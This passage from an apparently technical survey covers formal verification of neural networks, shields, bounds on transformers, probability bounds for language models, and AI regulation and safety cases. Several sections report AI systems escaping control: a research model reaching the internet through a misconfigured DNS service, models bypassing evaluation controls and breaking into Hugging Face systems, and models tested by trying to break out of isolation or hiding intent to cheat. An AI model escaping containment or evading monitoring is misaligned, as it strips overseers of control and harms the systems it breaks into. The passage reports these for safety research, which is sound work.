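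VIPER's trees show that a policy doesn't have to be smooth to be certified, since their actions jump at every threshold. The trees suit the verifier because each branch applies a simple rule to a region with straight sides. Certified policies don't have to be simple overall either. The cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole, needed only a 3-node tree, but HalfCheetah needed thousands of nodes. The main comparisons in these experiments measure reward, robustness and verification time, but not how complicated a neural policy is, which could be measured, for example, by finding the smallest network that reproduces its actions.

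### Backup controllers and shields

Engineers can also leave the learned policy uncertified and certify a simple backup controller around it. A program called a shield decides which of the two acts:

1. Before deployment, engineers find a set of safe states in which the backup controller provably keeps the system. The region of a Lyapunov certificate can serve as this set.
2. At each step, the learned policy proposes an action, and the shield bounds the states it could lead to.
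3. If all of them lie in the safe set, the system takes the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

Both choices keep the system in the safe set. The shield needs bounds on the physics for only a single step. It doesn't analyse the policy's network, so the network can have any size, weights or architecture.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A wall is 28 metres ahead, and the policy proposes holding the car's speed for a tenth of a second. This would leave 26 metres, so the shield allows it. Holding that speed for another tenth of a second would leave only 24 metres, so the shield brakes instead.

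Loose bounds do, however, make the shield intervene too early. If the shield overestimated the stopping distance by half, it would start braking 12.5 metres sooner than necessary. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the (DNN)² relaxation, give "costly conservative fallbacks" as a reason to want tighter bounds. A learned policy that often works close to the limit would lose the most performance, even if all of its actions were safe.

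In the obstacle example, the backup could be the policy that always steers left. The learned policy could steer either way, and the shield would take over only in the narrow band where the learned policy's command is unsafe. The extra node that repaired VIPER's Pong tree worked in much the same way.

A shield needs a safe fallback, a model of the physics and a reliable measurement of the state. An aeroplane in flight can't stop as a car can, so its fallback has to keep it flying safely. If a neural network estimates the distance to a wall from camera images, the guarantee also depends on that network, and verifying it raises the same difficulties as verifying an image classifier.

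## Bounds on transformers and language models

Most language models are transformers, the type of network with the most unsolved problems in the 2026 verification competition.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Attention heads then pass information between tokens. A head computes a query q, a key k and a value v from every token. To update one token, it compares that token's query with each key and averages the values accordingly:

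sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₗ), output = Σ aⱼvⱼ.

Here d is the length of each key, and the sⱼ are the scores. The middle formula, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. An affine layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, first queries by keys and then the softmax weights by values.

### Products, weights and normalisation

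Suppose a query is x and a key is 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1. Their product is at most 0.25. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses only the fact that both numbers lie in [0, 1], so its upper bound on the product is 1.

Methods such as CROWN bound the product of two numbers from above with a plane. The product is 0 when both numbers are 0 and 1 when both are 1, so the plane, whatever its slope, is at least 0.5 halfway between those points, where the true product is 0.25. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) uses the same argument to prove that methods that bound one operation at a time add up each operation's worst case, even when those worst cases can't happen together.

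Keeping the product x(1 − x) as a polynomial can tighten its bounds. With x = 0.5 + 0.5e and e between −1 and 1, the product is 0.25 − 0.25e², which gives the exact range [0, 0.25]. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generalisation of zonotopes that stores such polynomial terms.

Bounds on softmax lose precision in a different way, because separate intervals for the attention weights omit the constraint that they sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three weights in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. These intervals allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so a verifier using them can't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.7. Because the weights sum to 1, the second can be at most 0.3.

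Interval bounds also ignore the dependence between a token's attention weight and its value. Suppose one token has score x and value 1 − x, with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and another has score and value 0. The output is largest at x = −0.5, where the first token's weight is 0.38 and its value is 1.5, giving 0.57. Interval bounds combine the largest weight, 0.62, with the largest value, 1.5, although these occur at different x, and so give 0.93.

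In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) compute the tightest bound that score intervals allow when the values are fixed. They tested it on small image classifiers that treat image patches as tokens. When the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 49 patches and a radius of 0.03, the bound raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 46.5 to 92.5 per cent. With all ten digits and 16 patches, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent.

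More tokens also made certification harder. On artificial examples, the certified share fell from 18 per cent with four tokens to zero with 32. The average margin under attack also fell, from about 0.25 to 0.07, so loose bounds explain only part of the drop in the certified share.

Ataei proves that the computational hardness of certifying transformers comes from the product of query and key, whereas Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty to softmax. Ataei shows that finding an attention head's worst output is NP-hard when two tokens vary within boxes and one of them supplies the query, even with fixed values. Once the score between the two tokens can move by one or two units, no fast method can always estimate the worst output to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. If the query token stays fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case quickly.

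Transformers also normalise each token, usually before attention, by subtracting the average of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. If the numbers are nearly equal, the divisor is tiny, so this step can magnify small changes about 316 times, given the usual safeguard of adding 10⁻⁵ to the variance.

Bounding the variance one number at a time gives a very loose bound. A change of Euclidean length ρ can move any one of a token's 768 numbers by almost ρ, but it can't move all of them that far at once. Ataei calculates that adding up the separate worst cases overestimates the quadratic part of the variance by a factor of 767. Normalisation still limits the looseness. The squares of the normalised numbers sum to at most 768, so none can exceed about 27.7 before the network applies its learned scaling.

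Looseness then builds up with depth, because each layer computes its queries, keys and values from the previous layer's uncertain outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether verifiers could prove that a head's most-attended token stays the same under small changes in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. CROWN succeeded in 43.5 per cent of cases in the first layer and 0.2 per cent in the second. IBP's success rate fell from 52.3 to 26.9 per cent.

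### Transformers with a limited Lipschitz constant

Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all possible inputs, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved. Consider three tokens that are single numbers, 0, R and −R, and a head that uses these numbers directly as queries, keys and values. The first token's query is 0, so it attends equally to all three tokens and outputs their average, 0. Raising it slightly shifts attention towards R. The output's slope at that point is

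1/3 + 2R²/3,

where the second term is the variance of the three numbers. The slope is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100.

The theorem doesn't apply if the inputs stay within fixed limits, as normalised tokens do. The Lipschitz constant is then finite but depends on those limits. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), known bounds on the constant grow with the size of the input and the number of tokens.

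Kim and colleagues proposed basing attention scores on the distance between query and key instead of their product. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant if queries and keys share the same weights. *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that sharing weights lowers performance, and instead compares only the directions of queries and keys. LipNeXt, the largest certified image classifier described earlier, doesn't use attention.

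Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models while limiting the weights after every step. They removed normalisation and divided scores by d instead of √d, which gives attention a constant of 1 as long as the tokens stay small. In a network of N residual layers, each layer outputs

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

so its constant is at most 1 if the block's is. Looser weight limits let the tokens grow, and the constants then multiply from layer to layer. The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters.

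| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | none | 39.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the standard one. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification, since a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 10⁻²⁶³.

An accurate language model may not have to be so steep. The bound assumes the worst case at every layer, but on a batch of 393,000 tokens the largest activation in the last model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. The accuracy lost at a bound of 10 is also hard to interpret. Rescaling the scores is enough to lower the bound, so only certified accuracy would show what is lost by limiting it, and these results don't include certified accuracy.

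A tight Lipschitz bound may reduce performance less on easier tasks. A small model trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues warn, however, that the baseline may be poorly tuned. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) continues theoretical work on what such models can compute.

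### Certificates for text

Text needs a different input set from images, because words can't be changed by a small percentage as pixel brightness can. One option is to list the allowed replacements for each word, such as synonyms. In 2019, researchers used IBP to train and certify small, non-transformer text classifiers against such substitutions. In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues developed linear bounds for whole transformers, enclosing each product of query and key between flat surfaces. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) calls this work foundational but suggests that its bounds may be too loose for real-world models. DeepT extended zonotope methods to transformers in 2021.

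Ataei shows how to find the exact worst case for a single attention head when each word in a sentence is chosen from a list of candidates. With 20 words and five candidates for each, there are about 10¹⁴ possible sentences, but the method only has to solve five small problems, one for each candidate for the query word. This works because the other words contribute separately once the query word is fixed. The method doesn't extend to a whole network, because every later layer mixes the words again.

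The other option is a small region around the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues used this for some of the largest models such methods have been applied to, and the table gives their results. The upper limit is the share of inputs for which an attack found no counterexample.

| Model | Condition | Radius | Certified (%) | Upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | same most-attended token, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
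| GPT-2 small | same, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) | same, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 |
| BERT-tiny | same sentiment label | 0.002 | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 small | same next token among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

When the last test covered all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, the certified share fell to 40 per cent. GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes per input.

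Only the first row contains strict certificates. The others rely on an error estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and radius found no false results, but sampling can miss the worst case. Zhang and colleagues give a strict bound that could replace the estimate, but the results would be looser.

The regions are also tiny. Radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so these results don't cover even a one-word change. For the first layer of BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues also analysed regions up to 3,500 times as wide, each containing five paraphrases of a sentence. One attention head kept the same most-attended token in 43 to 57 per cent of cases, and the other did so in 0 to 57 per cent.

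Ataei gives strict bounds for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but only for one head at a time. When each token can change by 0.1 per cent of its size, the typical bound exceeds the true worst case by at most 0.9 per cent of the output's range of movement. When each token can change by 1 per cent, the excess is up to 13.5 per cent. The bounds are typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, but each takes about six minutes to compute when a head attends to 13 tokens.

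Certified stability can be a misleading measure of quality. Zhang and colleagues trained toy transformers with two heads and 1,218 parameters to spot repeated tokens. In the one they examined closely, the head whose attention was easier to certify was nearly inert, while the other responded to the input and did the useful computation. Choosing which head to remove by how easily its attention could be certified left an average accuracy under attack of 84.5 per cent over 20 training runs. Removing the head with the smaller gradient, a common rule, left 78.5 per cent. Requiring certified attention patterns could therefore favour heads that do not respond to their input.

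### Proofs that use the mechanism

The certificates above cover neighbourhoods of particular inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on accuracy over every possible input. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs (about 17 million), so running a network on all of them proves its accuracy, which averages 99.92 per cent. They wanted to know how much shorter a proof could be if it used an explanation of how the network works.

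The explanation is simple. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, whatever the query is, so the largest number receives most of the attention. The head then copies the number it attends to. Two successive simplifications shorten the proof:

1. Check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which supplies the query) and one other. If the network is right on every such sequence that can be made from an input's numbers, it is right on that input.
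2. Stop checking the third number value by value. Small numbers get little attention, so the proof can assume the worst about all numbers well below the largest at once.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Small numbers treated together | 2 million | 70.2 |
| Attention and direct path also simplified | 2 million | 61.0 |

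The first simplification makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five points. The second makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the proved accuracy by 25 points, although the networks are the same.

Much of this loss arises, as it does in IBP, because minimising two terms separately lets a token they share take two different values at once. Gross and colleagues reduced the problem by moving the average effect of the shared token from one term into the other, leaving only small deviations to minimise separately. Without this trick, the third proof gives 34.9 per cent instead of 70.2.

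Parts of the weights that have no known explanation cause a harder problem. The matrix that determines attention is a product of four smaller matrices. One simple pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number, accounts for nearly all of it and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. But if a proof simplifies each of the four matrices separately and assumes that their errors combine in the worst way, the error bound becomes orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof gives no useful bound on accuracy. In the actual network, the errors mostly don't reinforce each other. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks.

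Proofs that replaced the attention matrix with its one dominant pattern gave tighter bounds for the networks in which that pattern was more dominant. Short proofs of this kind therefore give tighter bounds for networks whose weights are close to a simple mechanism, even among networks that behave almost identically.

Follow-up work has covered other small mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid. Its explanation was more complete than earlier ones and gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier work had left the ReLU layers in these networks unexplained. The paper includes a formal proof of how such a layer contributes to the result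 through a form of numerical integration. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a test of explanations, since a wrong or incomplete explanation leads to a longer proof or a weaker bound.

### Bounds on output probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a reply to one given prompt passes a check. The check can be any program that always returns the same result for the same reply.

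BEAVER searches a tree of possible replies. One run of the network gives the probability of every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a branch gives the probability of a partial reply. Suppose that finished replies with a total probability of 0.5 pass the check, finished replies with 0.2 fail, and one unfinished reply has the remaining 0.3. The probability of passing then lies between 0.5 and 0.8. If another run shows that the unfinished reply ends and passes with probability 0.9, the lower bound rises to 0.77, and the upper bound stays at 0.8 because the other 0.03 is still unresolved. BEAVER always extends the most likely unfinished reply first, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer runs to resolve every reply above a chosen probability.

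This method runs the network on actual tokens, so it needs no relaxation and attention causes no looseness. That makes it practical for much larger models. Wadhwa and colleagues tested it on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and it took about two minutes per prompt. They called a prompt safe if the reply had at least a 0.9 probability of passing, and risky otherwise.

Of 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, BEAVER proved 279 risky and one safe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and left 20 undecided. On a test of insecure code, it left 40 to 54 per cent of prompts undecided, depending on the model. "Safe" is a weak guarantee, since it allows one reply in ten to fail.

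The remaining gap is the total probability of the unresolved replies, so it tends to be smaller for models that give short, predictable answers. Replies in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens. Suppose the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9. After 66 tokens, even the most likely reply has a probability below 0.001, the level at which BEAVER stopped searching in the code and toxicity tests. A model that could phrase a long, harmless answer in many ways would therefore be hard to certify as safe.

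### Certificates that rely on sampling

BEAVER's bounds are proven, but each covers only one prompt. To assess risk across many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary requests with texts written to make a model misbehave, and randomly sampled 300 combinations for each test. In a privacy test, they counted a combination as risky if it gave the model more than a 10 per cent chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the combinations in this test were risky for each model.

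The 42 per cent is a statistical certificate with a stated chance of being wrong. It applies only to prompts drawn at random in the same way, so it doesn't cover prompts chosen by an attacker. If all 300 sampled prompts had passed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of failing prompts would still be about 1 per cent. A service that received a million such prompts a day could then fail on nearly 10,000 of them.

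Most guarantees for large language models are statistical. Wadhwa and colleagues list statistical certificates for bias, reading comprehension, multi-turn conversations and tool selection by AI agents.

They also sampled the reasoning that two models write before answering, and used BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other, so certifying the reasoning alone would have missed these failures.

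### Conditions that nobody can state

A proof also needs a mathematical statement of the behaviour people want. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, that statement is complete, and only the bounds limit the proof. BEAVER needs no relaxation, but Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

Each check tests a substitute for the property of interest. The privacy check looks for 3,294 known email addresses, so a reply that reveals any other address passes. The toxicity check is another neural network, which fails a reply if any part of it scores at least 0.5. A proof about that score is only as reliable a guide to toxicity as the network that assigns it. No program can decide in general whether another program is secure, so the code check searches for known insecure patterns.

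Robustness certificates avoid the problem because they only require the answer to stay the same, so a model that consistently gives harmful advice can still meet the requirement.

Imperfect conditions can also favour the wrong behaviour, even when the bounds are exact. An empty reply reveals no addresses and contains no insults, so a model that returned only empty replies would always pass both checks, and BEAVER could prove this after a single run. Developers who needed such certificates would have a reason to make their models say less. They could require replies to be helpful, but they would then have to define helpfulness precisely enough for a program to check.

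## Proposals to require proofs from capable AI systems

Loose bounds can influence which AI systems people build only if somebody rewards certificates. So far the reward has mostly been a better result in a research paper. A stronger incentive is most likely to come from aviation, because its regulators already demand evidence before a system flies and some of its neural networks are small enough to verify.

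### Aviation rules and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to the comments as of September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. In the meantime, EASA applies its earlier guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on more highly automated systems.

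EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators that it expects evidence including robustness testing, controls on training data and monitoring after approval, with the amount of evidence matched to the risk. It didn't list mathematical proof. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that regulators haven't issued guidelines on the tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives, and EASA has called for more research to find workable ones.

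EASA treats proof as one possible kind of evidence. EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried mathematical verification on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. They concluded in *IPC Project ForMuLA* that such methods can help to assess a network's stability and robustness. Cofer (2023), presenting this work for Collins, called these methods an "anticipated means of compliance". Similarly, since 2011 a supplement to the main standard for conventional aircraft software has allowed, but not required, developers to replace some tests with proofs.

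The conditions resemble those for image classifiers. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, considers a surrogate network, which approximates a slower calculation. Around a given input X, each output fᵢ must stay between limits lᵢ(X) and uᵢ(X) for every input Z in a set Ω:

max over Z in Ω of g(Z; X) ≤ 0, where g(Z; X) = maxᵢ max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z)).

Suppose a bearing's predicted life has to stay between 90 and 110 hours, and the prediction actually ranges from 95 to 105. The largest value of g is −5, so the condition holds. A verifier that bounds the prediction between 85 and 115 computes an upper bound of 5 on g, so it can't prove the condition. The developer could look for a tighter verifier or a network that is easier to bound. But as long as regulators accept test results, the developer can submit those instead and leave the network as it is.

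More detailed instructions may come from a draft standard for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, which a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE presented in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Publication is planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes it as a process standard, which suggests that it covers how developers work and document their results more than which verifier they choose. EUROCAE lists a companion report with supporting information as a draft due in June 2027.

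The EU's AI Act applies to aviation mainly through EASA, whose proposed rules respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 of the Act requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It mentions backup plans and, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, but not proofs or bounds. For general-purpose models with systemic risks, the Act requires evaluations that include adversarial testing. The Act doesn't require a certificate in either case, though a developer could offer one as evidence.

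### Safety cases at AI companies

Leading AI companies have started to use safety cases, a practice from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include a proof but can also rest entirely on tests, operating records and expert judgement.

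OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards the company uses from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes them in detail. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training a model to behave as intended can yet prevent harm by itself. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try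 to break out.

In September 2026, a research model reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up network addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the work stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers.

This evidence is more like accuracy under attack than certified accuracy. It shows that known attacks fail, or that people catch the ones that succeed, but it does not rule out a better attack.

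OpenAI's reviews do reward one property of the model itself, which is how easy it is to monitor. The company counts a model that writes down its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that hides it. This could influence how developers train models, but it has nothing to do with tight bounds. OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules based on capability, and supports California bills on independent assessments and standards for auditors. These measures would increase demand for evidence but not for proofs.

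So neither the aviation rules, the AI Act nor OpenAI's procedures currently give developers a strong reason to prefer certifiable networks.

### The argument for requiring proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want a much stronger requirement. In *Provably safe systems*, they argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI with general intelligence. A test can miss a flaw that a cleverer adversary would find, and a system might behave well only while people are testing it. A valid proof avoids both problems, because no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem true. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make proofs practical, since a machine can search for them and a short, trusted program can check the results.

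Under these proposals, AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code that is easier to verify, instead of trying to bound today's networks as they stand. Special hardware would run only programs that come with the required proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a certificate that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. The specification can be probabilistic. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing.

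Loose bounds can rule out acceptable plans even when there is no neural network to analyse. Suppose an electricity grid has a 1 per cent chance of a blackout tomorrow if the AI does nothing, and the specification allows a plan to raise this to at most 1.1 per cent. A plan with a true risk of 0.8 per cent is acceptable, but if the verifier can only prove that the risk is below 3 per cent, the AI has to propose another plan or do nothing. Requiring proofs could therefore favour plans whose effects are easy to calculate over plans that work better.

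### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to mathematical models and not to the world. The threats people worry about most involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which are too complicated to model accurately. Even a perfect model would need starting conditions that nobody can measure. Dickson also doubts that AI will help much before it is too late, and argues that a certificate for a deployed system means little without continual inspections.

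OpenAI's DNS incident is a small example of the modelling problem. A proof that the research model couldn't reach the internet would have needed an accurate description of the network's settings. If the description had omitted the faulty setting, the proof could have been valid and the model would still have reached the internet.

Supporters accept that a certificate is only as reliable as its world model, and they have two main answers. The world model can include uncertainty, for example by allowing a range of probabilities where nobody can justify a single figure. Ammann also proposes checking whether observations still fit the model while the system runs, so that a backup controller can take over if they don't. This works only if the mismatch is detected in time, which is plausible for the voltage in a power grid but much less so for an AI's gradual influence on public opinion.

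Dickson's doubt about AI's usefulness seems less justified than it did in 2024, at least for proofs about software. The clearest sign is that a funder planned to pay for the missing skills, then decided it didn't need to.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme that originally aimed to put these ideas into practice. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

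In 2025 the programme was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose, but it cancelled the selection. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the decision to the expectation of David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, that ordinary frontier models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme redirected the £18 million for that work to verification tools. By May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely than before.

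ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for control systems that affect the physical world. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The agency is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI, but the change also moves the programme to an area where Dickson's objection is weakest, because what a program does on a processor is much easier to describe exactly than what a power grid's customers will do. The mandatory gatekeeper, which would have rewarded provable systems most strongly, no longer has an obvious route to adoption.

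### Would mandatory certificates favour less capable systems?

A government could still decide to require certificates. The argument that this would favour less capable systems depends on several premises, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

1. Developers can't avoid the requirement. No such requirement exists. Aviation comes closest, and it accepts tests.
2. The certificate has to cover the network itself. This is how researchers measure certified accuracy, but most of the proposals for capable AI concern programs, plans or whole systems.
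3. Networks that verifiers can certify perform worse than networks they can't. For photographs there is good evidence. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, De Palma's certifiable student had a standard accuracy 23 points below its adversarially trained teacher. Control policies sometimes gained reward from training on bounds, though their certificates covered less. For capable language models there is no comparable experiment.
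4. The gap persists as models and methods improve. The evidence is mixed. Large Lipschitz networks have nearly closed the gap in standard accuracy at a small radius, certified accuracy at 8/255 has hardly changed for years, and no theorem shows that a deep certifiable network has to be much larger than an ordinary one.
5. Developers can't recover the lost capability by placing an uncertified model inside a certified system. Shields for controllers show that they sometimes can. Nobody has an equivalent for open-ended conversation.

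The argument therefore applies most strongly to a rule that requires robustness proofs for the network itself at a large radius and accepts no other evidence, though nobody in the debate above proposes exactly that rule.

Developers could also certify less, which would be easier than weakening their models. They could choose a smaller radius, a shorter period or a condition that is easy to meet. Researchers already do something similar for honest reasons. For example, CAROL's certificates covered much smaller sensor errors than its training did. A badly written requirement might produce many weak certificates and leave capable models largely unchanged.

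### Checking each output

If making a network easy to analyse reduces its performance too much, developers can leave the network unchanged and check what it produces. The network can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small checker, the trusted kernel, accepts only valid proofs. The network can have any architecture and any number of unstable neurons. If it fails to find a proof, it can try again. With a 40 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, five attempts would produce at least one valid proof 92 per cent of the time.

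EASA already says that software tools may not need qualification (approval for use in safety-related work) if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. This rewards checkable outputs more directly than any of these rules rewards certifiable networks.

Output checking also favours programs that are easy to prove correct. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, contains about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues designed it with verification in mind, yet the proof they described in 2009 ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years. The effort was worthwhile, since Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, larger and messier programs will become provable and this bias should weaken.

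Checking a model's outputs guarantees nothing about its other behaviour. Much of what a language model produces, such as advice, has no specification precise enough to check. A model can also do damage before it delivers an output. 日本時事新聞 reported that, in July 2026, OpenAI models bypassed the controls on a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checking their final answers would have been too late to prevent the break-in. Proofs about the software that contains an agent would help prevent such damage, as long as they cover every way the agent could escape.

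### Using AI to find tighter proofs

AI can also search for better proofs about an existing network. This remains sound because the kernel rejects any invalid proof, whoever wrote it. ARIA adds that the kernel's feedback is harder for an AI to exploit than ordinary tests, since a proof has to cover every case.

A mathematical insight can replace a large amount of case splitting. Branch and bound with DeepPoly needs more than half a million cases for the network that finds the largest of 20 numbers. If an AI proved that the output never falls when an input rises, two runs of the network, one with every input at its minimum and one with every input at its maximum, would give the exact output range.

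It is unclear how often trained networks contain regularities like this. The small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had a simple mechanism, but parts of their weights had no known explanation, and those parts made the shortest proofs useless. Unless NP equals coNP, some networks have no short proof for an AI to find.

Ammann's preferred alternative for complicated systems is a neural certificate. An AI trains a function, such as a Lyapunov function, whose existence implies that the system is safe, and a checker confirms that the function has the required properties. Ammann expects checking a certificate to take far less computation than finding one. But when the certificate and the controller are both neural networks, the checker has to compute bounds on them, and those bounds are again loose. For the quadrotor with eight variables, the check took 8.9 hours.

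Developers give up predictability, because the search for a proof may take a minute or never finish. A failed search doesn't show that the network is unsafe. People also have to put more trust in the specification and its assumptions, since they can still read these when an AI has written a proof of a million lines.

### Replacing bounds with estimates

The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) has explored giving up soundness altogether. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies heuristic arguments, which treat the parts of a calculation as unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

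If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then x and 1 − x each average 1/2, so the first estimate of the average of x(1 − x) is 1/4. But one factor falls as the other rises, giving them a covariance of −1/12. Adding this to the estimate gives the exact average, 1/6. Interval bound propagation (IBP) also ignores this connection, but it has to cover the worst case, so its upper bound on the product is 1.

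The difference grows with the size of the network, because an estimate can account for terms of opposite sign cancelling and IBP can't. A network whose terms cancel could therefore still get a useful estimate, which removes one of the main pressures that IBP puts on weights. A requirement based on estimates might instead favour networks whose internal values follow simple statistical patterns.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested a related idea on transformers with one to four layers. The methods estimated how often a model would predict a particular token on random inputs, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates with about four billion runs, but allowed each method only 65,536. At a rate of one in a billion, ordinary sampling with 65,536 runs has about a 1 in 15,000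 chance of producing the token even once.

They compared two approaches. Importance sampling mostly samples inputs likely to produce the token, then corrects the estimate for that bias. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values and uses it to estimate the probability of events too rare to observe, which is closer in spirit to heuristic arguments. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

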